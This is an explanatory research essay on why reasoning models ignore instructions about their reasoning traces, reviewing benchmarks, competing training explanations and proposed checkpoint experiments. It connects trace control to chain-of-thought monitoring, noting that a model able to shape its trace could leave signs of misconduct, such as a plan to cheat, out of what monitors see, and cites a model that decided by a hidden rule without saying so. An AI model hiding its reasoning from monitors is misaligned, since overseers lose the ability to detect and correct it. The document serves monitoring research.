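# Experiments to find out why reasoning models lose control over their reasoning text

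## What is control over reasoning text, and how is it measured?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Alibaba's Qwen3 models all work this way. The working, sometimes thousands of words long, appears between special markers and is called the reasoning trace; many papers call it the chain of thought, or CoT. The reply to the user that follows is the answer text.

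A user can give instructions about the answer text ("reply in capital letters") or the trace ("reason in capital letters"). Models follow instructions about the answer text fairly well and instructions about the trace badly. In an example from *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the user tells DeepSeek-R1 to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words. The model correctly answers 15, but its trace opens with a full sentence about what the user wants.

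Trace control, which the literature calls CoT controllability, is the share of traces that comply with an instruction about the trace. The control gap is the compliance rate in the answer text minus the compliance rate in the trace, for the same instructions and questions. Both measure only whether a prompt can steer the text. A model might shape its trace for some other reason and still score zero on trace control, as Nishimura-Gasparian points out in a research note that the evaluation organisation METR published in April 2026.

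### From base model to reasoning model

Most explanations of the gap start from training. Developers train a reasoning model in stages, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not consistently reason before it answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to do so. Developers collect questions with long worked traces and answers, usually from an existing reasoning model, and train the new model to reproduce the traces and answers. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to make the model more likely to produce the better response in each pair, and reinforcement learning (RL) is the final stage.

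To find out which training stage damages trace control, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, because a finished model reflects the effects of every stage. The Allen Institute for AI releases checkpoints for its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the training stages of the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, in order: pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, SFT, preference tuning and RL. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which studies 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, reports that preference tuning used roughly 200,000 preference pairs and RL used roughly 105,000 prompts. The family also includes a branch in which RL starts directly from the base model, without SFT or preference tuning.

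### One step of outcome-only RL

In outcome-only RL, the reward depends only on the final answer, not the trace. The training program picks a question with a known answer, such as a competition maths problem, and has the current model attempt it several times. Each attempt includes a trace and a final answer. A checker compares each final answer with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

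Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets three right. The mean reward is 3/8, so each correct attempt scores 5/8 above the mean and each wrong one 3/8 below it. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts in proportion to 5/8, and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones in proportion to 3/8. This comparison with the group's mean is the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Olmo 3 uses a variant of GRPO; the standard version also divides each attempt's difference from the mean by the spread of rewards in the group.

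The training step credits each attempt as a whole, without identifying which sentences of the trace helped. When an output ends with the right answer, a stock opening phrase gets the same credit as the decisive lemma.

As an objective, training looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,(z,a)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

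Here $x$ is a question, $z$ a trace, $a$ the answer text, and $\pi_\theta(z,a\mid x)$ the probability that the model assigns to that trace and answer together. The term on the left is the expected reward, averaged over questions and the model's own attempts. Because $z$ does not appear in $r$, the trace affects this term only through the answer it leads to.

The term on the right is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ (usually the checkpoint from which RL began):

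$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,(z,a)\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z,a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z,a\mid x)}\right]$$

If the model now opens its traces with some phrase 90% of the time, and the reference model did so 30% of the time, each such opening adds log 3, about 1.1, to the penalty, which is then multiplied by $\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started, while a small one lets it move further. Setting $\beta = 0$ removes the penalty, as in Olmo 3 Think's RL stage. The penalty covers trace tokens as well as answer tokens, and it is the only part of the objective that depends directly on the wording of a trace.

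If a prompt asks for reasoning in capitals and two attempts reach the right answer, one in capitals and one not, the objective gives both a reward of 1. Whether compliance then falls over thousands of such steps can't be determined from the objective alone and has to be tested by experiment.

### ReasonIF

Kwon and colleagues built ReasonIF to measure the gap. Each of its 300 items pairs a question with one instruction. The questions come from five existing test sets and range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). There are six types of instruction: reason in a named language, stay under a word limit, end with an exact disclaimer, wrap the reasoning in JSON (a structured data format), use only capital letters, or use no commas. A program marks each trace as compliant or not, using a language-identification tool for the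 named-language instruction and string rules for the other five, so the scoring doesn't depend on another chatbot's judgment.

The researchers tested six open models: GPT-OSS in two sizes, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. On average, 15.6% of reasoning traces complied with the instructions. When the same instructions applied to the answer text, compliance was 57.3%, a control gap of 41.7 percentage points. Qwen3 had the highest answer compliance, at 78.7%, but its trace compliance was 25.0%. No trace from any model satisfied the JSON or capitals instruction, although GPT-OSS-120B satisfied the JSON instruction 75% of the time in answer text. The exception to the low trace compliance was the language instruction, which DeepSeek-R1 followed every time.

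Kwon and colleagues measured the answer-side figure with a separate prompt instead of checking the format of the model's ordinary reply. The prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning inside the answer, between special tags, and to format that reasoning according to the rule. This has the advantage of comparing reasoning with reasoning. But the model has usually solved the problem in its trace before it writes the answer-side version, and it may well be easier to put a finished solution into capitals than to search for one in capitals. Some of the 41.7 points could come from that difference, and the experiment can't determine how many.

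Another concern is that "format your reasoning" doesn't make clear which text the rule covers. Kwon and colleagues tested three models with a prompt that explicitly named the thinking tags and found no significant change in compliance.

The gap between answer compliance and trace compliance can also mislead when reported alone, because it can narrow while trace compliance falls. Qwen3's gap was 69.8 points on GSM8K and only 26.2 on the harder AIME problems, but trace compliance tended to fall on the harder question sets in all six models. The gap evidently narrowed because answer compliance fell even further, so a study needs to report both compliance figures.

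Kwon and colleagues suggest that RL with checkable rewards may have caused the poor trace scores. This is a conjecture, because they tested finished models, with no earlier checkpoints to compare.

### CoT-Control

The other standard benchmark, CoT-Control, is much larger. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues introduced it in 2026, and OpenAI now runs it on its new models. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that accompanies the release), it contains over 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the trace. The problems include exam-style questions, function calls and repairs to real software.

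*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) uses the benchmark's three categories of instruction. A suppression instruction tells the model to leave something out of the trace, such as a particular word. An addition instruction tells it to put something in, such as a marker before each sentence. A style instruction tells it to write the whole text differently, for example in capitals or in Spanish. The paper describes the original result as much the same as ReasonIF's, in that models mostly fail to follow instructions in the trace but readily follow them outside it.

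Models score very low on CoT-Control. Nishimura-Gasparian measured an average of 2.9% across four open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, before any extra training. OpenAI reports results by trace length because longer traces are harder to control. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its generation, controlled 1.3% of traces around 5,000 tokens long.

Two figures reported for CoT-Control may not come from the same version of the test. OpenAI left one instruction type out of its GPT-5.6 results, and Nishimura-Gasparian stopped penalising synonyms of a forbidden word. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that figures from two publications can differ because of how they were scored.

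### Where the numbers mislead

Models satisfy some instructions by accident. Kwon and colleagues set ReasonIF's word limit at the 20th percentile of GPT-OSS-120B's normal trace length, so that model would comply 20% of the time even if the instruction had no effect. The other five models typically write longer traces, so their accidental rates are lower, but nobody has published how much lower. A score of 15% on this instruction would therefore be accidental for GPT-OSS-120B but could reflect real compliance for DeepSeek-R1.

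The language items have a chance rate too. Of the 52, 14 require English, so a model that always reasons in English scores 27%. Kwon and colleagues report that all six models scored above 27% on language, but the weakest of them may simply have reasoned in English by default.

An easy way to isolate an instruction's effect is to run the same questions without it and subtract that compliance rate from the rate with it. Van Deventer and colleagues did this, and the correction can be large. GLM-5.2 avoided first-person words 84% of the time when told to and 79% of the time without the instruction, so the instruction accounts for five points. When the task was to omit a given word, the instruction raised the same model's compliance from 37% to 69%. That 32-point increase is much better evidence of control, even though 69% is the lower score.

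Scores near zero have a different defect because they have no room to fall. If a checkpoint from before RL and the finished model both score 0%, comparing them doesn't show whether RL reduced control. The JSON and capitals items make up 90 of ReasonIF's 300, and judging by the six models' results, they would be useless for tracking a decline. Zero successes in 47 JSON items is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 6%. A test of how RL affects control has to use instructions that the earlier checkpoint follows reasonably often.

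Partial credit helps somewhat, because it detects compliance that a yes-or-no rule misses. Van Deventer and colleagues score the capitals task by the fraction of letters that are capitals. GPT-OSS-120B gets 15% on that scale, compared with 0% under ReasonIF's yes-or-no rule. But partial credit has its own chance rate. Traces written with no instruction score about 3% on the capitals task, because sentences start with capitals.

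An average over different kinds of instruction can hide movements in opposite directions. Van Deventer and colleagues scored twelve models on eight tasks (two suppression, three addition, three style). Averaging their task scores by category for two pairs of related models gives this:

| Model | Suppression | Addition | Style | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
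| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 12% | 46% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1% | 23% | 70% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26% | 10% | 24% | 19% |

The overall average control score roughly quadrupled from Qwen3-32B to the newer Qwen3.5-27B, while the suppression score fell to zero. From DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro, the average nearly halved while suppression rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. These are separate releases, not checkpoints from one training run, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of RL. Still, a single "controllability" number could rise in an experiment even though the model had lost the ability to withhold a word. The pattern extends beyond these two pairs, since suppression scores mostly correlated negatively with scores in the other categories across all twelve models.

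Suppression scores also depend on how much a model writes about its instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian found that Qwen3.5 models write about the instruction very often in their traces. A trace fails if it repeats the forbidden word, even just to note that the word is forbidden. This may partly explain Qwen3.5-27B's score of zero.

### Why the cause matters

Control over reasoning text matters in practice because developers use automated monitors to check traces for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test, and a model that controls its trace could leave those signs out. If a model cannot keep a single word out of its trace on request, it presumably cannot keep a plan out either. OpenAI reasoned this way in its system card for GPT-5.5, where it described the model's lower trace control as "increasing our confidence in the reliability of our CoT monitoring". The drop was tiny,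 from 0.7% for GPT-5.4 to 0.4% for GPT-5.5 on traces of around 5,000 tokens, according to the later GPT-5.6 system card.

The blogger thezvi objected in *GPT 5.5* that a near-zero score could mean either that the model is unable to do what the user asks with its trace, or that it is able to but disregards what users say about the trace. People who rely on a monitor should be reassured only if the model is unable to comply.

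There was already some reason to doubt that low scores would last. Nishimura-Gasparian raised them with a small amount of fine-tuning, and noted that the scores of OpenAI's own models had risen from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 15.4% for GPT-5.2, with OpenAI apparently unsure why. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model, that Astra controls its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, according to the system card, control rose from 1.7% in GPT-5.5 to 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol and then to 60.9% in Astra. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the model.

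## Which explanations compete for the loss of control?

Nobody has yet established why reasoning models ignore instructions about their reasoning traces. Most papers on the subject give the cause only a sentence or two, so their remarks need some reconstruction before an experiment could refute them. Six explanations are worth testing. Three concern what training did to the model (drift, selection and early loss), and three concern what goes wrong when the trained model writes (length, channel and opening). Explanations from the two groups can be true together. For example, the model could drift into a fixed opening during RL.

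### Drift

Kwon and colleagues come closest to proposing drift, since they remark, in their conjecture about RL, that training focuses little on the traces. They don't describe a mechanism, but a plausible one starts with a model that follows some trace instructions before RL. RL then trains it on questions that mostly carry no such instructions, and the updates change weights that also support instruction-following. Some of these changes damage compliance in the trace. Because the reward doesn't depend on compliance, no later update repairs the damage, and it builds up.

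When training doesn't maintain compliance, random drift could improve it or reduce it. Most changes reduce it, because few of the possible traces comply. For example, there are far more ways to write a trace with commas than without them. Answer text has some protection because the checker has to find the final answer, so RL rewards at least a little formatting discipline there.

The drift explanation depends on the assumption that the weights RL changes to get more answers right also support trace compliance. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) seem to assume something similar in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, where they recommend alternating training objectives so that the model periodically returns to following instructions.

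The drift explanation says that loss of control depends on how far RL moves the model from its starting point, not on what is rewarded. To test this, two RL runs could move the model equally far, one rewarding correct answers and the other giving rewards at random. If control fell only in the first run, that would be strong evidence against drift. No such comparison appears to have been published for trace control.

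### Selection

Under the selection explanation, obeying an instruction about the reasoning trace makes the problem harder to solve, so compliant attempts fail more often. RL then lowers their probability, and the model learns to ignore such instructions. This formulation is also a reconstruction, although several papers provide evidence that obeying makes problems harder to solve.

An example shows how selection differs from drift. Suppose a prompt asks for reasoning in capitals, and four of the model's eight attempts comply. Under selection, one compliant attempt and three non-compliant ones might reach the right answer. The mean reward is 1/2, so each correct attempt counts +1/2 and each wrong one −1/2. The compliant attempts sum to −1 and the non-compliant ones to +1, so the update moves the model away from capitals. Under drift, capitals make no difference to accuracy. Two of the four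 attempts in each group succeed, both sums are zero, and this prompt doesn't push compliance in either direction.

In general, let $p$ be the probability of complying, $q_c$ the chance of a correct answer when the model complies, and $q_n$ the chance when it doesn't. The expected reward is $p\,q_c + (1-p)\,q_n$. If $s$ is the model's log-odds of complying, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the reward pushes $s$ in proportion to

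$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = p(1-p)(q_c - q_n)$$

Selection requires $q_c < q_n$. Under drift, $q_c = q_n$, so this term is zero and any fall in $p$ is a side effect of updates on other prompts.

The selection explanation also has a weakness, because the formula applies only to prompts that contain a trace instruction, and a plain maths question contains none. Selection must therefore act either directly, through whatever instructed prompts the training set includes, or indirectly, with RL favouring a certain way of working on plain questions and that habit then overriding instructions. The indirect version is much harder to distinguish from drift.

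The evidence that compliance costs accuracy comes mainly from work on the language of reasoning. *PolyMath*, a multilingual maths benchmark, includes a test in which the prompt told the reasoning model QwQ-32B to respond in the language of the question. *PolyMath* (2025) reports the following changes:

| Language | Traces in that language | Score | Implied loss per switched trace |
|---|---|---|---|
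| Italian | 0.8% → 97.6% | 49.6 → 46.5 | 3 points |
| German | 0.6% → 80.2% | 50.7 → 43.5 | 9 points |
| Swahili | 1.8% → 55.2% | 40.0 → 28.0 | 22 points |

The last column is a rough calculation that assigns the whole loss to the traces that changed language. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) and *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) also found that controlling the language of the trace tends to lower accuracy.

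But these models have already been trained to reason. A model that has practised reasoning in English will probably do worse in Swahili because of that practice, so the performance loss could be a result of training rather than a cause of what happened during it. Selection can explain the loss of control only if the performance loss exists before RL starts. Further training can also change the size of the performance loss. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), Garcia and colleagues used SFT and RL to move a model's reasoning into German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss of performance. Nishimura-Gasparian found that fine-tuning models to follow trace instructions had a mixed effect on accuracy.

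Selection also seems to have trouble explaining the pattern across instructions. Adding a disclaimer to the end of a finished trace should hardly affect performance, yet GPT-OSS-20B never complied with that instruction when Kwon and colleagues tested it. Models followed the language instruction best, even though it can hurt performance substantially. This doesn't clearly refute selection, because some developers, including Mistral with its Magistral model, reward a consistent trace language during training.

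The selection explanation would be wrong if, at the checkpoint just before RL, complying with the instructions that the model later stops following did not reduce accuracy. Testing this requires comparing accuracy with and without compliance on the same questions. Kwon and colleagues found an average correlation of +0.78 between trace compliance and accuracy across their five question sets, probably because hard questions lower both rather than because compliance helps.

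### How RL can reinforce useless text

The sums cancelled exactly in the drift example, but they usually won't in a real group of eight attempts. When they don't, the update reinforces whatever text happened to accompany the correct answers. The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that traces fill up with useless text in this way.

The post builds on *Do models say what they learn?*, an experiment in which researchers used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model to decide loan applications. The reward followed a simple hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide by nationality but rarely mentioned nationality in its reasoning. Andy Arditi, one of the researchers, tested whether this reasoning affected the decisions by forcing the trained model to answer immediately, without reasoning first. Most of its decisions stayed the same.

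Another rule in the experiment, which favoured applicants with negative net income, shows how irrelevant text can gain an advantage. A model that discusses income will normally reason that high income is good and then make the wrong decision. Traces about something else earn more reward by comparison, so RL reinforces them even though they don't help the model find the rule.

This gives drift a concrete mechanism. Even if ordinary prose and capitals work equally well, chance imbalances will push the model toward one of them. If they push it toward ordinary prose, the model samples capitals less often. Once it stops sampling them, outcome-only RL has no compliant attempts left to reinforce. The same process occurs in small biological populations, where a gene variant can take over without offering any advantage.

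Selection is harder to test because non-compliant traces might earn more reward merely by accompanying better reasoning, perhaps because the model writes ordinary prose when it recognises the type of problem. RL would then suppress compliance even though complying does no harm. To find out whether compliance itself lowers accuracy, an experimenter has to impose it on randomly chosen attempts instead of comparing the attempts that happened to comply with those that didn't.

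The loan task favours the argument because a model can apply the rule without writing anything down. In competition maths, odd-looking text may help the model reach the answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that cutting traces off where they became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%. The argument therefore shows that RL can reinforce useless text, but not how much of a typical trace is useless.

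### Length

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, propose that long reasoning makes models worse at following an instruction because it puts more distance between the instruction and the text it governs. They tested 23 models on maths problems with constraints that a program can check, and compliance fell as reasoning traces grew longer. Their constraints mostly applied to the response as a whole, so applying this explanation to control over the trace is an extrapolation. If it holds there, RL would weaken control by lengthening traces, so that the model pays less attention to the increasingly distant instruction as it writes.

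A longer trace also gives the model more chances to break the rule. If each sentence has a 0.5% chance of breaking it, independently of the others, a trace of 40 sentences complies 82% of the time and one of 400 sentences only 13% of the time, even though the model is no worse at following the rule in any given sentence. Some of Nishimura-Gasparian's examples look like this. GPT-OSS-20B avoided the forbidden word "overlap" until the end of its trace, and GPT-OSS-120B put a required phrase at the start but did not repeat it at the end.

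The length explanation depends on the model being able to comply at the start and losing control later. It can't account for a trace that breaks the rule with its first word, because that trace would have failed at any length. Van Deventer and colleagues found that for four instructions, including capitals and numbered sentences, about 98% of the failed traces broke the rule with their first token. Length can therefore explain very few of the failures on those instructions. It could still explain failures on instructions to leave something out, which a trace can break at any point.

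The link between length and attention is also in some doubt. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that reasoning reduces a model's attention to the constraints in the prompt, but the length of the reasoning had no meaningful correlation with how well the model followed them.

### Channel

A model might also ignore trace instructions because it has learned that instructions apply only to the answer. In SFT, it sees traces in ordinary prose followed by answers in whatever format the user asked for. Preference training may reinforce this contrast if the judges compare only answers. The model would then learn to write in its usual working style after the marker that opens the trace, and to do as the user asked after the marker that closes it. This account is a reconstruction, and none of the papers discussed here proposes it in full.

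Kwon and colleagues raise a related possibility, that a model can't tell which part of its output counts as "reasoning". Naming the thinking tags in the prompt made no significant difference, which is evidence against this. It isn't evidence against the channel explanation, because a model that has learned to exempt its trace from instructions would still do so when told where the trace begins and ends.

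The channel explanation holds only if the markers themselves lower compliance. In that case, the same model should follow the instruction much more often when it writes its first attempt at a problem outside the markers. If compliance stayed just as low there, the channel explanation would be hard to defend. ReasonIF's answer-side scores can't settle this, because they mostly don't come from first attempts.

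### Opening

Van Deventer and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the rest of the trace continues the pattern set by a non-compliant opening. If the trace starts with "Okay, let's see" in ordinary type, a model trained to continue text plausibly would carry on in ordinary type, even if the prompt asked for something else.

Van Deventer and colleagues studied finished models, so the training half of this explanation is inferred. On this account, most correct attempts begin with the same stock phrase, RL reinforces the phrase along with everything else in those attempts, and the phrase becomes more likely until an instruction can no longer prevent it. A stock opening could plausibly spread this way, but SFT on traces that all begin alike could also have established it before RL began.

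This explanation assumes that the model is still able to comply and fails only because its reasoning starts badly. The strongest evidence against it would be a trace that begins compliantly and then reverts to ordinary prose. Nishimura-Gasparian reports one such trace from GPT-OSS-20B, which was told to alternate upper and lower case, started correctly and eventually reverted. But that is a single transcript with an unusually tedious instruction, and Van Deventer and colleagues found that supplying compliant first words often raises compliance considerably. Instructions to omit a word are a bigger problem for the explanation. An opening like "Okay, let's see" doesn't violate them, so a fixed opening can hardly be why models fail to follow them.

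### Early loss

Finally, the loss of control may come mostly from SFT, with RL contributing little. The long traces used in SFT typically respond to plain questions, so they don't show a trace changing at the user's request. Training on them could make the model lose any control it had over its traces, or teach it to write traces without learning to control them. RL would then start from a model that already ignores instructions about its trace.

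No paper discussed here argues that this is the main cause, but some of Fu and colleagues' results fit it. SFT on 18,000 long traces cut the share of problems on which the base model Qwen2.5-7B met every constraint from 16.0% to 7.9%. RL afterwards lowered it only to 7.6%, but that may be close to what the model scores by accident, in which case there was little compliance left for RL to remove. RL applied directly to the base model also lowered the share, to 10.5%, so SFT can't be the only cause.

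If the early-loss explanation is right, the checkpoint just before RL must be nearly as bad at following instructions about its reasoning text as the finished model. If that checkpoint followed those instructions well and the finished model didn't, the explanation would be wrong for that model.

### Why the correlation with RL can't decide

These explanations usually start from the observation that models that have had more RL tend to control their traces less. There are exceptions, such as the rise in OpenAI's scores from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, and even a perfect correlation wouldn't identify the cause.

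As an outcome-only run goes on, the traces usually get longer, their style settles, their opening words become more uniform, and the model moves further from its reference model. Because these changes happen together, a graph of trace control against RL steps would look much the same with trace length, uniformity of openings or distance from the reference model on the horizontal axis. Selection also fits this graph, because more steps mean more chances to penalise compliance.

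Comparisons between different models are even weaker evidence. A developer who uses more RL may also use longer traces in SFT, so control lost during SFT could produce the correlation between RL and lower control even if RL caused none of the decline. Control can also change without further training. Nishimura-Gasparian found that GPT-OSS models complied less at higher reasoning-effort settings, which lengthen the reasoning without changing the weights.

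### What makes a test discriminating

A test discriminates between two explanations if they assign clearly different probabilities to its result. For explanations $A$ and $B$ and a result $E$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the result should change the odds. When it is close to 1, the result should barely change them, even if the effect is large or statistically significant.

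Running RL for twice as long and checking whether control falls further fails this standard for drift, selection and length, because all three make a further fall likely. If its probability is about 90% under each, observing it doesn't help us choose between them. The experiment does help distinguish these three from early loss, under which the probability of a further fall might be only 30%.

Imposing compliance at random on a pre-RL checkpoint separates drift from selection much better. Suppose the chance of finding that compliance lowers accuracy is 90% under selection and 30% under drift. The chance under drift isn't zero because following an instruction could lower accuracy without that loss driving the decline in control. Finding a loss would then favour selection by three to one, and finding none would favour drift by seven to one, so the test is more informative when it finds no loss.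 These probabilities are illustrative, and researchers would need to write down their own before running the experiment.

The six explanations aren't mutually exclusive, so the tests should also estimate how much each cause contributes. Suppose RL lowers trace control from 40% to 10%. Holding trace length constant recovers 12 of the 30 lost points, supplying a compliant opening recovers 15, and doing both recovers 20. The two effects then overlap by 7 points, and something else accounts for the remaining 10. An experimenter can measure the overlap only by running all four combinations: neither change, each one alone, and both together. The shares will also differ between instructions. A fixed opening could cause most of the failures to write in capitals and hardly any of the failures to omit a word, so researchers need a separate estimate for each type of instruction.

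## At what point in training does control fall?

A checkpoint sweep is the most direct way to find out when a model loses control over its trace. The experimenter gives the same questions and trace instructions to the base model, the model after SFT, the model after preference training and many checkpoints from the RL run, then plots trace control over the course of training. Nobody appears to have published a sweep for trace control, so the curves described here are predictions.

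Researchers have measured other traits across training checkpoints, and most of the method also applies to measuring control over reasoning text. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests whether RL makes a model more inclined to pursue subgoals such as gaining power. It scores 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think on the same 76 tasks: one checkpoint after SFT, one after preference tuning, 13 from the RL run (steps 50 to 1,375) and the final release.

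It also cuts responses off at 1,024 tokens, which would be too short for trace control. Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per response during RL, according to *Olmo 3*, so most traces would be cut off. Those traces would always fail an instruction to finish with a disclaimer, and they would have fewer chances to break an instruction to avoid a word.

### What to record at each checkpoint

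Besides trace control, the experimenter needs to measure answer compliance, accuracy, trace length, KL divergence from the model at the start of RL, and how often traces begin with the same word. Some of these measures can be misleading.

KL adds up over the tokens of a trace, so a model that writes traces twice as long can double its KL without changing any more per token. Reporting KL per token as well as per trace helps distinguish drift from longer traces. Measuring KL on questions without trace instructions is also better. On questions with them, a fall in compliance raises KL by itself, because the model now writes non-compliant traces that were less likely at the start of RL.

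Openings have a similar problem. If 95% of the traces that should be in capitals start with an ordinary "Okay", at most 5% can comply, so control and openings would be correlated whatever caused the failure. A fairer measure is the share of traces that open with "Okay" when the prompt contains no instruction.

The base model is hard to test because it doesn't write a trace between markers unless the prompt shows it how. A few worked examples can do this, but examples that follow an instruction also show the model how to comply. The SFT checkpoint must therefore be tested with the same prompt. Without a comparison to the base model, a low score after SFT could mean either that SFT destroyed the model's control or that the model never had any.

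With 300 questions and a control score of 15%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a fall of 3 points between neighbouring checkpoints could easily be chance. Asking every checkpoint the same questions reduces the noise somewhat, but five checkpoints with thousands of questions each would probably be more useful than 16 with 300. For scores near zero, the probability that the model assigns to compliant tokens is a more sensitive measure than the compliance rate.

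### The curve each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Before RL | During RL |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss | Control drops at SFT, or is low from the start | Little further fall |
| Drift | No particular prediction | Slow fall that follows KL, even with random rewards |
| Selection | No particular prediction | Fall that follows accuracy gains, and no fall with random rewards |
| Length | Drop when SFT lengthens the traces | Fall as traces lengthen, recovery if they shorten |
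| Opening | Drop if SFT standardises the first words | Fall as more traces begin the same way |
| Channel | Drop when SFT introduces the thinking markers | No particular prediction |

A large drop in control at SFT would count against drift and selection as the main causes, at least in the versions that attribute the loss to RL. But it would fit the other four explanations about equally well, because SFT lengthens traces, standardises their openings and introduces the markers at the same time.

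The length explanation makes the most exact prediction. If each sentence is an independent chance to break the instruction, $C_0$ is trace control at the start of RL, $L_0$ the mean number of sentences then, and $L$ the number later, control should be roughly

$$C = C_0^{\,L/L_0}$$

If control starts at 40%, making traces 20% longer would lower it only to 33%. A fall to 10% would require traces about two and a half times as long. If control fell that far while length barely changed, extra chances to break the rule could explain only a small part of the drop. The formula doesn't cover any effect of distance from the instruction.

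Selection is harder to detect from a training curve. If selection is the cause, control should fall as accuracy rises, but most of the rise in accuracy usually has other causes. Suppose that complying lowers accuracy by 10 points and that RL reduces compliance from 40% to 10%. The lost compliance then raises accuracy on those prompts by only 3 points (0.3 × 10), which would be hard to distinguish from the much larger overall improvement.

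### Why curves that move together decide little

Accuracy, trace length and KL usually rise together during RL, so a steady fall in control will correlate almost perfectly with all three. More checkpoints from the same run wouldn't help separate their effects, because they would follow the same trends.

A stretch of training in which the quantities diverge does help, and Olmo 3 Think seems to have had one. *Olmo 3* reports that reward rose steadily throughout the 7-billion-parameter model's RL run, while responses first became slightly shorter and then slowly lengthened. If control fell during the early dip in length, longer traces couldn't have caused that part of the fall. Length would be a much more plausible cause if control rose during the dip and fell later. The reported lengths are averages over training prompts, so the experimenter would first have to confirm that the dip also occurs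 on the test questions.

Separate runs can further disentangle the quantities. The Olmo team trained its base model with rewards assigned at random, and performance stayed flat or got worse on every benchmark. Measuring trace control during such a run would help distinguish drift from selection.

A single run with random rewards wouldn't be enough, since chance determines which habits it reinforces. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) takes eight pretraining checkpoints from two small model families, including Olmo 3, and trains each one twice with correct rewards and eight times with random ones, for 500 updates per run. The same design would suit trace control if it started from checkpoints that can follow trace instructions. The comparison should match runs by KL rather than number of steps, because random rewards may move a model less in the same number of updates.

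The Olmo team also compared RL on two early base models that had seen different amounts of reasoning text. Response length stagnated in the model that had seen too little. The length explanation predicts no loss of control in such a run, but the drift explanation still predicts one.

The closest published study of how a trace property changes during RL is *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026). It measures monitorability, which is how much a monitor can learn from the trace about what drove the model's answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju trained two small reasoning models with RL for 800 steps on various kinds of data. In the main test, they planted hints in the prompts and had a second model judge from the trace whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the judge's true-positive rate multiplied by its true-negative rate, so it runs from 0 to 1.

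| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All domains mixed | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated because they are measured from the starting model to the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and noise alone would make the best of several checkpoints look like an improvement. The differences between kinds of training data are still informative. Accuracy kept rising in most runs, but its correlation with monitorability was positive in some domains and negative in others. If trace control behaves similarly, testing checkpoints from one run on one kind of data could give a misleading picture of RL in general. Xiong and colleagues started from models that had already had SFT on long traces, so they couldn't have tested for early loss of control.

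### Olmo 3 as a test bed

Olmo 3 suits this experiment because its public checkpoints include one from the end of each stage and many from within the RL runs. The sweep would also take a manageable amount of compute. Running ReasonIF's 300 items once on 16 checkpoints would take about 70 million tokens, based on the mean response length of 14,628 tokens that *Olmo 3* reports for RL.

The main difficulty is that Olmo 3 Think's RL stage combines outcome-only RL on problems with known answers with other kinds of training. About 29% of its prompts (30,186) contain instructions that a program can check, and the model earns a reward of 1 only if it satisfies all of them. Another fifth are chat prompts scored by a language model. Practice at following instructions might protect trace control, so a flat curve wouldn't show that outcome-only RL is harmless. Anyone running the sweep should also look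 in the released training code to see whether the checker removes the trace before scoring a response. If it doesn't, this RL stage rewards trace compliance directly.

This practice clearly improved how well the models follow instructions in general. *Olmo 3* reports these scores on IFEval and IFBench, two benchmarks of checkable instructions:

| Model | Benchmark | After SFT | After preference tuning | After RL |
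|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Think 7B | IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
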